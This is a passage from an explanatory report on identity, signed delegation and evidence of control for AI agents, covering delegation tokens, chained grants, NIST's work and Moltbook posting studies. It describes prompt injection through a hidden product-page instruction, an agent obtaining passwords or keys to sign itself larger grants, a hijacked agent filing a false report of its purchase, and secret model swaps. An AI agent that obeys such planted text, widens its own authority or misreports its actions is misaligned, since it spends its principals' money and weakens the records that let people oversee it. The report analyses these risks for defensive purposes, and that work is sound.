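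The paper considers escrow appropriate only where people have more to fear from companies than from the state, and where courts credibly constrain whoever does the tracing. It explicitly leaves open whether China meets these conditions, although that is the most important question for this system. The paper predates the public launch, which it projected for the third quarter of 2026, so it has no figures on how often authorities trace an agent or for what reasons.

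Under this system, a victim cannot find out who is behind the pseudonym either, and has to get the authorities to start the process. For an unpaid lamp order, that may be more trouble than the money is worth. If the wholesaler is in another country, it may be impossible, since He and colleagues know of no agreement between countries to recognise each other's agent identities.

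## Signed delegation from a person to an agent

The lamp wholesaler can get a person's name from an identity check, but not whether that person let the agent spend €4,000. To show that they did, the person has to put the permission in a form that the wholesaler's software can check, and the agent has to present it with the order. This kind of permission, which lets an agent act for someone within stated limits, is called a delegation. Many people give the agent their own password instead.

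### Lending the agent a password

According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, handing over personal or work passwords has quickly become a common way to give agents access. This is convenient because the agent can immediately do whatever the person can, but it ruins the record of who did what. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, points out that a log may show that an employee's account accessed a system, but not whether the employee did it, the agent did it for them, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

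As after Moltbook's leak, guilty people can offer the same excuse as innocent ones. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone did something they later deny. NIST notes that financial transactions and sharing health information depend on it.

Long-lived API keys have the same defect. A single key often gives access to the whole service, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs.

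In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so it acts under its own name. An agent that changes servers for a particular engineer sends its own name and the engineer's with each request. It can then do only what both are allowed to do, and the log shows both names.

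Some companies keep passwords away from their agents by routing requests through a proxy, a program that adds the password to each request before forwarding it. This makes the passwords harder to steal, but Thakker warns that if all the agents share one password behind the proxy, the agents look identical in the logs again.

A company can impose such rules on its own agents, but a shop has little control over how its customers set up theirs. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

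### Three tokens in place of a password

Websites solved a simpler version of this problem years ago. A person can let an online calendar read their flight itinerary from an airline without giving it their airline password. The calendar gets a token, a small piece of data that grants access for that purpose only. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0. An extension, OpenID Connect, handles the login, and companies such as Google act as "OpenID providers" that confirm who has logged in.

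*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends these standards to agents. The user logs in with an OpenID provider and gets a user token, as in an ordinary login. They then register the agent, which gets its own token containing an identifier and, if useful, a description of what the agent can and can't do. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both of these tokens and sets out what the agent may do.

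The signature is a number that software computes from the token's contents and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this secret key signed exactly these contents. Suppose a hotel owner wants an agent to furnish some rooms. The delegation token might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | Reference to the hotel owner's user token |
| Agent | Reference to agent A's token |
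| Goal | Furnish 20 guest rooms |
| Scope | Buy furniture and lamps |
| Spending limit | $50,000 |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027 |
| Further agents | Up to two links |
| Withdrawal | Web address where a shop can check that the grant still stands |
| Log | Web address where a shop can record what the agent did |
| Signature | Computed from all of the above with the owner's secret key |

The example is invented. Most of its fields follow South and colleagues' description, while the one on further agents comes from a later design.

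If a token like this had included the lamp shop manager's €500 limit, the wholesaler's software could have refused the €4,000 order without any information about the shop's internal affairs.

The agent's own token can also prevent mistakes that occur when a service has no information about the agent's limits. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text and logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's account. The portal gives it a file that includes a specialist's video. The agent ignores the video and recommends a diagnosis, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If a token had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have requested that a human watch the video.

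A delegation is only as reliable as the identity behind it. South and colleagues allow the user's identity to be anything from an email account to a government-backed digital identity. Someone with a throwaway email account can therefore sign a valid delegation without the wholesaler knowing who they are.

The scope of a delegation can be hard to write in a form that software can enforce. A $50,000 limit is easy to enforce, but "furniture that suits an old building" is not. South and colleagues recommend strict machine-readable rules for the resources an agent may use, such as particular files, websites or accounts, with ordinary language only as additional guidance. A language model could draft the rules from the user's instructions, and the user would correct and approve them. South and colleagues admit that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, especially when the rules are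 long.

OpenID also weakens privacy, because its providers take part in every login and can see which services an agent visits. South and colleagues consider verifiable credentials, which are signed documents that a service can check without always contacting one provider. They also let the user reveal only what a purchase requires. These credentials protect privacy better, but OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew and revoke tokens.

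### One order through a chain of agents

Agents often pass work on to other agents, so a shop may have to check several grants at once. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) sets out rules for this in the Agent Identity Protocol. An agent may pass on some or all of its authority, but no more. To do so, it adds a signed link to the chain of grants, giving the next agent's identity, that agent's limits and the reason for the delegation.

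Suppose the hotel owner signs the grant above on 1 December. Agent A plans the rooms and leaves the lamps to agent B, which may spend up to $5,000 on lamps until 15 January. B finds 40 bedside lamps for $4,200 and sends a wholesaler the order along with the chain. The wholesaler's software then does four things:

1. It checks the owner's signature on the grant to A and A's signature on the link to B. If anyone has changed a figure since, the signature no longer matches.
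2. It compares the two grants. B's limits on money, goods and time all fall within A's, and the owner allowed further links.
3. It looks up whether the owner or A has withdrawn their grant.
4. It compares the order with B's limits and accepts it.

If B orders $6,000 worth of lamps instead, the software rejects the order, even though A could have placed it. B can't raise its own limit without invalidating A's signature, so it would have to ask A for a new link.

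All of this depends on the wholesaler running the checks. A wholesaler that ignores the limit and ships the lamps may have trouble collecting the money. South and colleagues argue that signed delegation could serve as a security procedure under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught.

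The spending limit has a bigger gap. If B places a $4,200 order with each of three wholesalers, all three accept because each order is below $5,000, and B has spent $12,600. A could also give 20 other agents $50,000 each. Each of those links is within A's own $50,000 limit, but together they allow $1 million of spending.

Prakash acknowledges that the budget in a token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, and that the software running the agents has to add up the spending. The hotel owner therefore has to trust A's side to keep count. It would probably be safer to put the $50,000 with a bank or card company that sees every payment and can decline any that would exceed the limit.

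If the owner sells the hotel and withdraws the grant on 10 January, any wholesaler that then checks whether the grant is still valid will refuse both agents, because B's authority depends on A's. This works even if the owner doesn't know that B exists. But a wholesaler that doesn't check will keep accepting B's orders until 15 January, and the withdrawal doesn't stop lamps that have already shipped.

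How quickly a withdrawal of authority takes effect depends on how shops check that authority. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November webinar in which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank compared several methods. Finland runs a service that lets websites check in real time whether one person may act for another. A shop can check a signed credential without an internet connection, but it has to go online to learn whether the person who granted the authority has since withdrawn it.

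Prakash mostly avoids the problem by making tokens expire in under an hour. His protocol has an optional list of revoked keys, but neither of his two implementations enforces a check against it. Short expiry limits the damage from a stolen token, but the hotel owner's two-month grant would need roughly 1,500 renewals. That is too many to sign by hand, so a program would have to sign them on the owner's behalf, and withdrawing the grant would mean stopping that program.

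Withdrawing a grant doesn't stop the agent, which can keep using any other access it has. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites survey figures from the vendor Kiteworks suggesting that 60% of organisations can't quickly shut down a misbehaving agent.

### Speed and attacks in tests

Checking all these signatures takes almost no time. In Prakash's tests, checking a token with a single grant took 0.049 milliseconds in the programming language Rust and 0.189 milliseconds in Python. Each link added about 340 to 380 bytes. A chain with five links was under 2.5 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to check.

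He also ran a complete task in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Creating, extending and checking the chain took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. That is an average over only ten runs on one computer, but the share is so small that more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

The times don't include checking whether someone has withdrawn a grant. The protocol is fast partly because the shop's computer does everything locally, and contacting a distant server would take longer. Even then, the language model would probably still be the slowest part by far.

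Prakash then tried six kinds of attack, 100 times each:

| Attack | Agent Identity Protocol | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the grant | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altering a token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Passing power on more often than the grant allows | Rejected | Accepted |
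| Passing power on without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |

The protocol stopped all 600 attempts, while a system without signatures stopped none. This is good evidence that the software enforces its own rules, but weaker evidence of security, because repeating the same forbidden request 100 times is closer to one test than to 100. The last two attacks also break rules that ordinary tokens don't have, so ordinary tokens allowed them, as expected.

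Nobody tried to spend the same budget at several shops or to use a stolen token before it expired, although these attacks would worry the hotel owner most. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone can't prevent the second attack and that the connection carrying it has to provide protection. NIST points to an existing remedy called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires whoever presents a token to prove that they also hold a particular secret key, so a thief who copied only the token would fail.

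For now, the bigger problem may be that many services don't require a token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. None had authentication. MCP has since added OAuth as an option.

### Where the standards stand

NIST published the concept paper for its agent identity project on 5 February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, and whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task.

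NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that about 650 responses came in by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that standards are usually much more mature when NIST starts this kind of project. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them. NIST has since widened the work from agents inside companies to include those that consumers use.

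On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as follows. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from the person it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should step in when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. A log that the agent can't alter should record its actions.

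The hotel owner's token covers much of this, but it doesn't supply the log and can't make shops check for withdrawals. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. It plans to run demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with worked examples.

Long delegation chains remain an open problem. In a commentary on the concept paper, the software vendor WorkOS writes that the difficulties begin when agent A starts agent B and B calls agent C, and that NIST treats this as unsolved. Prakash explains that with ordinary OAuth, only the server that issued a token can narrow its permissions, so A would have to go back to that server for every helper agent. Within one company this only causes delays, but different companies may have no server that they both trust.

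Several drafts before the IETF, which sets internet standards, address parts of this. When Prakash reviewed them in early 2026, one tied an agent's identity to its owner's but covered only two parties. Another had an authorisation section that read only "TODO Security". NIST has named another proposal, Transaction Tokens, as a possible way to reduce authority at each step, but Prakash found that the draft for agents worked only within one organisation's systems and passed on authority without reducing it. His own protocol handles chains between organisations, but it is a proposal with test software, and nobody had tried it with real users when he published it.

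Systems that agree on a token format can still interpret the words in it differently. The hotel owner wrote "furniture and lamps", but the wholesaler's catalogue may have a category called "fixtures". South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent translate the limits into its own system's terms and send them back for approval. In their example, an accounting agent confirms that it will read only two columns of one dataset. This is sensible for a single link, but over five links, each translation could move the limits further from what the person meant.

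### What a valid token doesn't prove

A valid signature proves that a person or program used the user's key, but not that the user read or understood the grant. South and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the user's signature ensures the user "knowingly granted" the listed powers.

In their own design, an AI company may register the agent automatically in the background, and a language model may write the rules that the user approves. In Prakash's walkthrough of his protocol, "the human's system" signs the first grant. The person asked for some research, and their software turned that request into a budget and a list of tools. Even a person who sees each grant may click "allow" out of habit, a problem for human oversight generally.

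An agent may also obtain the means to sign. NIST warns that MCP lets agents ask their users for more information during a task, and that agents may use this to request passwords. If the hotel owner's key is stored on the same computer as agent A, or is protected by a password that A has obtained, A might be able to sign a larger grant for itself, and the signature would look valid to the wholesaler.

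The token also doesn't prove that a purchase was what the person wanted. The owner had plain bedside lamps in mind, but B could buy 40 purple ones without breaking any rules. Eichholtzer rated existing digital identity systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but said that confirming that a particular action falls within an agent's authority is still "to be built". Such a check would catch only purchases outside the grant, so it would still allow the purple lamps.

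Hijacking is more serious. An agent reads web pages and messages as it works, and an attacker can plant instructions in them (prompt injection). For example, a dishonest seller might hide an instruction in a product page to buy the most expensive model, and B might obey and order $4,900 worth. The order is within B's granted authority, since the owner signed the grant, A signed the link, the amount is within the limit, and nobody has revoked anything. According to Prakash, a token cannot address misuse within the granted scope. Thakker told Help Net Security that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

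The records may then make matters worse. Zuplo quotes a May 2026 guide from six national cyber agencies, which describes an agent with too much access acting under a trusted identity and producing logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection". An investigator at least knows that the log is ambiguous when a password is shared, whereas a complete chain of valid signatures looks like proof that everything went as planned.

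Limits are still worth having because they cap the loss. The dishonest seller got $4,900 from the hotel but could not have got $50,000 from B in one order. South and colleagues make the same argument for restricting access to files and accounts, since even an agent that has been tricked can't use the ones it has no access to. An owner who expects trouble could let B choose the lamps but make the final purchase themselves. Similarly, Thakker would let an agent propose a change to a company's servers but require the usual review before anyone applies it.

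A seller who has checked a valid token is in a stronger position than one who relied on a familiar login. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a business can already hold someone to what their agent did if the agent reasonably seemed to have permission. South and colleagues hope that verifiable grants will reduce the need for that doctrine. Such grants clearly help an honest wholesaler, but the hotel owner will probably find it harder to dispute an order that carries their signature, even if a stranger's hidden text caused the agent to place it.

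A trustworthy record of what the agent did would help. Prakash's protocol lets the last agent add a signed report of its result and costs. By default, this is the agent's own account, so a hijacked B could falsely report a routine purchase. The delegating agent or an outside auditor can verify the result and add a signature, but the protocol doesn't require this. A receipt from the wholesaler would be better evidence of the price and the goods, though not of why B chose them.

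Finally, the agent behind a key can change. Ramil and colleagues describe how someone could register an agent properly, build a good reputation for it, and then secretly swap in a different model. The key and all the grants that name it still work after the swap.

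## Evidence that a person controls an agent

The lamp shop's manager could pass an identity check and sign a delegation without knowing how to switch the agent off. Neither step tests whether the manager controls the agent. Control is easier to check in parts, because different people may have different parts of it.

### Five powers that make up control

| Power | Who has it in the lamp shop | Evidence of it |
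|---|---|---|
| Writing the instructions | The technician now, though the former marketing employee wrote the current ones | Configuration files and a history of changes to them |
| Holding the keys | The technician has the administrator password; the former employee may remember the wholesaler login | Login records, or a key that someone replaces on request |
| Paying for the model and host | The shop, through a subscription in the manager's name | Billing and hosting records |
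| Approving actions | Nobody, because orders go out without an approval step | Recorded approvals, or a test order that waits for one |
| Stopping the agent | The technician; the cloud company could also switch off the machine | A stop on request |

The shop has most of these powers, so the wholesaler can treat it as the operator even though no single employee has all five. Identifying the operator is harder when the powers are split among separate people, for example when one person writes the instructions, a friend lends the account and a third person pays. To end an ongoing problem, the wholesaler then needs whoever can stop the agent, but to recover money it will care more about who gave the instructions and who pays.

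Paying for an agent gives the manager a way to stop it by cancelling the subscription, though perhaps only at the end of the month. A hobbyist who runs a free model on a home computer may have all five powers but no bill to show as evidence.

Finding the machine doesn't prove who controls the agent either. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes how the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's character is on the owner's computer or a rented one, while the model may run in several data centres during a single task. The agent can edit this file, and an attacker can trick it into doing so.

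### How easily someone could fake the evidence

The list below ranks the evidence from hardest to easiest to fake. The ranking is based on this report's own reasoning about what a cheat would need, not on an experiment.

| Rank | Evidence | What a cheat would need | What it leaves open even if genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stop or change made on demand | The real operator's help, or a way to trick the agent | Who else has the same power |
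| 2 | Billing and hosting records, direct from the company | Someone else's account or payment card | Who writes the instructions |
| 3 | Logs that an outside party keeps | Someone else's login, or a route around the logging | Anything that never reached the log |
| 4 | Behaviour seen from outside | A timer, a script or a suitable prompt | Which person is behind it |
| 5 | Configuration files or logs that the claimant supplies | A text editor | Whether the agent ever used them |

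To test the technician's control, the wholesaler could ask him or her to have the agent ignore all emails for a randomly chosen period, such as 14:10 to 14:40, and then start answering again. If the agent does so, the technician can direct it or can reach someone who can. A requested change in what the agent does is stronger evidence than a requested phrase, because anyone with a stolen key could post the phrase, and anyone who can write to the agent might persuade it to post the phrase.

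A test like this would help with a kind of dispute that has already occurred. On 4 February, a Moltbook agent called SHAKEAI announced that a prominent agent, eudaemon_0, had adopted its rules. Lewis recounts that eudaemon_0's account denied this six minutes later. Readers had only the two accounts' conflicting statements. If SHAKEAI's operator had claimed to direct eudaemon_0, asking the operator to silence eudaemon_0 for an hour would have been a good way to check.

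The test works only if the operator wants to pass it. An operator who wants to avoid blame can deliberately fail the test and say that the agent belongs to somebody else. An investigator then needs records to show that the operator controls the agent.

Billing records are good evidence when they come from the company that issued them, since that company has little reason to lie about who its customer is. A PDF invoice supplied by the claimant should rank lowest. Even a genuine record may name an employer, a parent or someone whose card was stolen, instead of the person who controls the agent.

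Logs vary more, and the technology that protects them can make them look stronger than they are. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what the common protections establish. This is a conceptual paper without tests, but the distinctions are useful:

| Protection | What it supports | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the record | The record matches the one that somebody fingerprinted | That the record was true |
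| A copy of the fingerprint with an outside service | The record existed by that date | When the event happened |
| A signature | A particular key signed the record | That the signer was honest or had authority |
| A recorded approval | Somebody recorded a decision | That the approver understood it |

Suppose that on Wednesday the shop writes a false log in which the technician approved the lamp order on Monday. If the shop fingerprints the log that afternoon, the fingerprint will match for years. A fingerprint from Monday would be much better evidence, because nobody knew then that there would be a dispute.

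A log can also be accurate but omit the event that matters. Brömme suggests measuring coverage, the number of required events that appear in the log divided by the number that should appear. If the wholesalers' records show 40 orders and the shop's log contains 36 of them, coverage is 0.9. The total of 40 has to come from an independent source, because a total taken from the shop's own log would be 36, and coverage would be 1 despite the missing orders.

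*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering and relied on coding agents to build it. One of the platform's reports calculated the pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it left out checks that never ran. An audit also stopped running, and nobody got a warning. The operator learned not to trust a check just because it passed, and deliberately recreated failures to see whether the checks would catch them. Similarly, until somebody has used an emergency stop, people are only assuming that it works.

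Configuration files are in some ways the most direct evidence of who directs an agent. According to *When Agents Talk*, the files behind Moltbook's agents set their beliefs, personality and posting rules. But anyone can write such a file in minutes and backdate it. A file is more convincing if an outside service holds its change history, or if its instructions explain details of the agent's behaviour that the claimant could not have known from the agent's public posts.

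### Li's study of posting times

An agent's public behaviour is usually the only evidence a stranger can collect without anyone's cooperation. Li used it in a February 2026 study of Moltbook to estimate how many agents were really acting on their own.

OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, and at launch Moltbook instructed them to leave at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while people prompt agents at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Four gaps of 4 hours give a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.16.

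The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first two weeks. Li used only posts for the timing, because agents also write comments in reaction to others, and only agents with at least five posts. That left 9,838 agents:

| Coefficient | Li's reading | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

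Among the Moltbook agents that posted often enough to measure, Li classified 54.8% as human-influenced. Most agents (82.4%) had too few posts, so the human-influenced group was only about one in ten of all the agents in the data. Headlines wrongly presented the 54.8% as a majority of all Moltbook's agents.

Li also looked for the first appearance of six of Moltbook's famous themes, such as machine consciousness. None came from an agent with clearly regular timing, and three came from agents with a coefficient above 1.0. The agent that posted the first anti-human manifesto had a coefficient of 0.881, in the unclear range, but Li still judged the theme likely to be human-driven because its share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after the site's shutdown.

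Li also used that shutdown, the 44 hours offline after the database leak, as the main test of the method. If the coefficient separates agents that depend on people from agents that don't, the two groups should return at different times. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. That is far above the overall figure, which Li gives as 36.9% here but 54.8% in the main results. Li concluded that human-influenced agents had returned first and that the method therefore captures a real difference.

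### Problems with the timing method

An agent that wakes on schedule may decide it has nothing to post. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wakes from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore √(1 − p) for any fixed interval between wakes.

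The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75, meaning the agent posts on more than three out of four wakes. An agent that posts on one wake in five has p = 0.2 and a coefficient of √0.8, or about 0.89, which puts it in the unclear range even though no human has intervened. The agent that posted the anti-human manifesto has a coefficient of 0.881, which is what one would expect from an automatic agent that posts on about 22% of its wakes. The timing therefore can't settle whether the manifesto was an AI's idea.

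Skipped wakes can't explain agents with coefficients above 1.0, at least over a long record, because √(1 − p) never exceeds 1, but other events can, such as a change of schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data, Moltbook changed its instructions from a visit every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that posted on every wake for two days before the change and one day after it would have 12 gaps of four hours and 48 gaps of half an hour. The mean gap would be 1.2 hours and the standard deviation 1.4 hours, giving a coefficient of 1.17. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced, although it followed its schedule.

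Short records make such errors more likely. An agent with five posts has only four gaps between posts. If three of them are 4 hours and the last is 28 hours because the owner's laptop was off for a day, the coefficient is above 1.0.

The shutdown raises the same problem. It left a gap of at least 44 hours in the record of every agent that posted both before and after it. An agent with ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 has a mean gap of 8 hours, a standard deviation of about 12.6 hours and a coefficient of variation of 1.58. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one. If it stayed in, the test is partly circular, because most of the agents that returned within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, and the gap would have made their timing look irregular.

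A simpler objection to the test is that Moltbook had reset every agent's key, so a human had to log each one back in, even those that ran entirely on a timer. A quick return therefore shows that the owner was paying attention that day. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more, which would explain some of the result, but the owner of a fully automatic agent can be attentive too. Li also writes that agents on timers "required no manual reconfiguration" after the restart, which is hard to reconcile with the reset.

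The drop in certain themes after the restart is ambiguous for similar reasons. The phrase "my human" fell to about a quarter of its earlier share, but Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own suggestions to agents. If a theme that came from the platform can fall that far, a drop in other themes is not good evidence that they came from people.

Li had no set of agents whose real mode of operation was known, so the method could only be checked against other clues. Timing was almost unrelated to the type of X account an owner had or to signs of human influence in the content of the posts. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, was 0.04 in both cases. Li takes this to mean that each clue captures something different about an agent. That is possible, but the result would be the same if some of these clues had little to do with human influence.

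Lewis offers a reasonable way to use timing despite these problems. Posts exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night for a week, are strong evidence of automation, but irregular posts are not proof of a human. A mention or another program can also trigger an agent, and agents retry after hitting a limit on requests. Zerhoudi and colleagues show that an agent can be both irregular and automated. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, yet the typical gap between actions was under four minutes and often under one. They set the threshold at 0.7 and counted comments as well as posts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Li's.

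Speed is better evidence than regularity. Lewis found that eudaemon_0 once published two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, which is faster than any person can type. Lewis concludes that such patterns rule out human puppeteering. That goes a little too far, because a person could have written or commissioned both comments earlier and sent them with a script. *When Agents Talk* describes spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute and attributes them to humans using programs to post through agent accounts.

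Regular timing is just as easy to produce. Someone who wants hand-written posts to look autonomous can use a timer on any computer to schedule them four hours apart and get a coefficient near zero. Li argues that keeping this up would take sustained effort, but concedes that sophisticated operators could schedule their prompts.

The 54.8% therefore probably overestimates how many of these agents had a person prompting them, though nobody can tell by how much from timing alone. It would be unwise to use the coefficient to decide who was responsible for any one post.

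### Whether agents resemble their owners

Timing might at best show that a person was involved, while evidence suggesting which person has to connect the agent to someone in particular. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, tested whether Moltbook agents write like the people who claimed them. They matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared the agents' posts with up to ten of each owner's recent tweets.

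They measured 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood, and habits such as asking questions or using capitals. For each feature they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the owners and their agents come in exactly the same order and 0 if there is no relation. After they corrected for the number of tests, 37 of the 43 correlations were statistically significant. The effect disappeared when they randomly reassigned agents to owners, so it doesn't come merely from everyone on Moltbook liking the same subjects.

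The correlations are small, however:

| Feature | Rank correlation between owner and agent |
|---|---|
| Share of capital letters (the strongest) | 0.174 |
| Talk of cryptocurrency | 0.166 |
| Negative mood | 0.153 |
| Median of all 43 features | 0.067 |
| Words of joy | 0.001 |

Luo and colleagues point out that ten tweets give a noisy picture of a person, and that earlier research found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.15 between the same person's style on different platforms. By that standard the agents resemble their owners quite well, but even the strongest correlation between agents and owners accounts for only about 3% of the variation in rank.

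They also used software that scores the overall similarity of two texts. True pairs scored 0.288 on average and random pairs 0.205. With more than 10,000 pairs, the difference in averages is certainly real. But the score isn't much help for judging a single pair, because the scores of true pairs have a standard deviation of 0.171, about twice that difference. If random pairs vary as much and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an agent's true owner would score higher than a random stranger about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method would therefore be hopeless for picking the right owner out of thousands of candidates.

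Some owners may have typed their agents' posts themselves, which would make the agents resemble their owners without any AI involved. To address this, Luo and colleagues removed 2,142 agents with a coefficient of variation above 1.0, following Li's method. Of the 37 features that had been significant, 32 remained significant. This is reassuring, but only about 39% of the agents had enough posts to calculate a coefficient, so most of those left in the sample had not been tested.

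The resemblance also held among agents with no public profile text, where 33 of the 37 features stayed significant. Luo and colleagues think it develops mostly through everyday use, as agents read their owners' messages and files. They couldn't see the agents' private configuration files, so they can't rule out that owners deliberately wrote much of it into them.

The direction of influence is less certain than the paper suggests. Its introduction states that the owners' tweets all came before the agents, but according to its description of the data, each owner's latest tweets were collected on 7 February, including any posted after the agent started. An owner who tweeted about their agent's posts would have increased the similarity.

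Zerhoudi and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that agents rarely inherit their creators' identity. They compared agents' profile descriptions with their owners' and found only 1.9% overlap in vocabulary. However, 71.1% of the owners had a default picture and no description, and short profiles reveal little about writing style. The two studies are compatible if agents introduce themselves as generic assistants but write a little like their owners.

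How much agents reveal about their owners may be the more useful finding for accountability. Luo and colleagues used a language model to search agents' posts for private information about owners. Counting only the model's most confident results, they found some in the posts of 34.6% of agents, usually about the owner's work. One agent described a daily report that included the weather for the children and the App Store ranking of its owner's ski-tracking app, which it named. A detail like that could lead an investigator to one person much faster than patterns in capitalization could. It could also be false, since agents make things up, and two of the researchers found that about 12% of the confident results they checked were wrong.

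An agent's resemblance to a person is weak evidence that the person controls it. The lamp shop's agent would probably still write like the marketing employee who left two months ago. An operator could also make an agent resemble someone they wanted to blame by copying that person's public tweets into a prompt and asking for the same style.

### Acting without prompting while under control

An agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does between human instructions, is separate from control, meaning who could step in. An agent that posts all night while its owner sleeps is highly autonomous, but its owner can rewrite its instructions or delete it in the morning. Readers could therefore wrongly infer from Li's categories that only human-influenced agents have an operator and that autonomous ones have nobody behind them.

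A person can also strongly influence an account's posts without controlling the agent. A thief with a stolen key can write a post by hand but can't change the agent's instructions or switch it off. Even a perfect test of who prompted a post would therefore not identify the operator.

*When Agents Talk* calls it "delegated agency" when people write the instructions and software carries them out unattended. One example is the agent eudaemon_0, which produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, far too many for its user to have approved each one. According to Lewis, most were about trust between agents, and the agent's regular work for its user was building a security tool for agents. The user probably didn't choose the words, but had given the agent the job that shaped what it wrote about.

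Ferris and Bonilla's healthcare platform shows that a person can control a project while doing very little of the work, by making a few decisions about what becomes permanent or reaches the outside world. Agents wrote the code and other agents reviewed it, and the operator could not realistically read all of it. She approved the plan for each feature, tried out the results on a private copy and decided what went live. She also chose which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions, and kept real patient data out of their reach. This is one case, reconstructed from interviews and project records, so it doesn't show that the method is safe in general.

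Those decisions are also easier to prove than constant supervision. An investigator could look for a recorded approval before each release and check whether the agents' accounts lack access to the patient data. If an agent can publish changes without the operator's approval, that approval is customary but not enforced.

Several parties can share control over an autonomous agent. Moltbook writes part of the instructions for the agents on its site, in a file they fetch on each visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts per day fell by 48% when Moltbook redesigned this file around 1 March. They had only four days of data after the change and no comparison group, but a drop of that size suggests that one edit affected thousands of agents at once. An owner who objected could still withdraw their agent by removing the file from it.

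An agent can also be autonomous with hardly anyone in control. When the lamp shop's agent placed its €4,000 order, nobody had prompted it, but the technician could have stopped it, so it was still under the shop's control. If the technician had also left, with the only copy of the administrator password, the agent would have kept answering messages and ordering lamps, and the manager could only have stopped paying for it.

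## When an organisation or a hidden group is in control

A claim procedure like Moltbook's assumes that each agent has one owner, who also runs it. But one operator may run dozens of agents that look independent, or one agent may work for a company in which different people wrote its instructions, hold its keys and give it tasks. In both cases, an honest claim can still give the wrong idea of who is in control.

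### Many agents with one operator

There is nothing wrong with running many agents openly. For example, a shop that runs 30 agents under its own name misleads nobody. If the shop passes them off as 30 independent parties, it is carrying out a Sybil attack.

Reid and colleagues give the example of a reputation system in which agents rate the agents they have dealt with. An operator registers agents A, B, C and D, and has A, B and C report good experiences with D. A buyer who looks up D sees three good reports and no sign that they come from D's own operator. In a marketplace, a seller could similarly pose as several competitors to get around the rules against price-fixing.

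Vote counts on Moltbook can be unreliable. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. The top post had 730,718 points, about 27 for every agent in the data. Someone may have voted with many silent accounts, or exploited a flaw in the voting system that one agent had described in a post with working code.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for agents that might share an operator:

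| Signal | What they found | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate posts | 4,300 texts, posted 20,211 times in total | Agents copied a template |
| Shared timing | 160 pairs of agents that were mostly active at the same times | The agents ran on the same timer |
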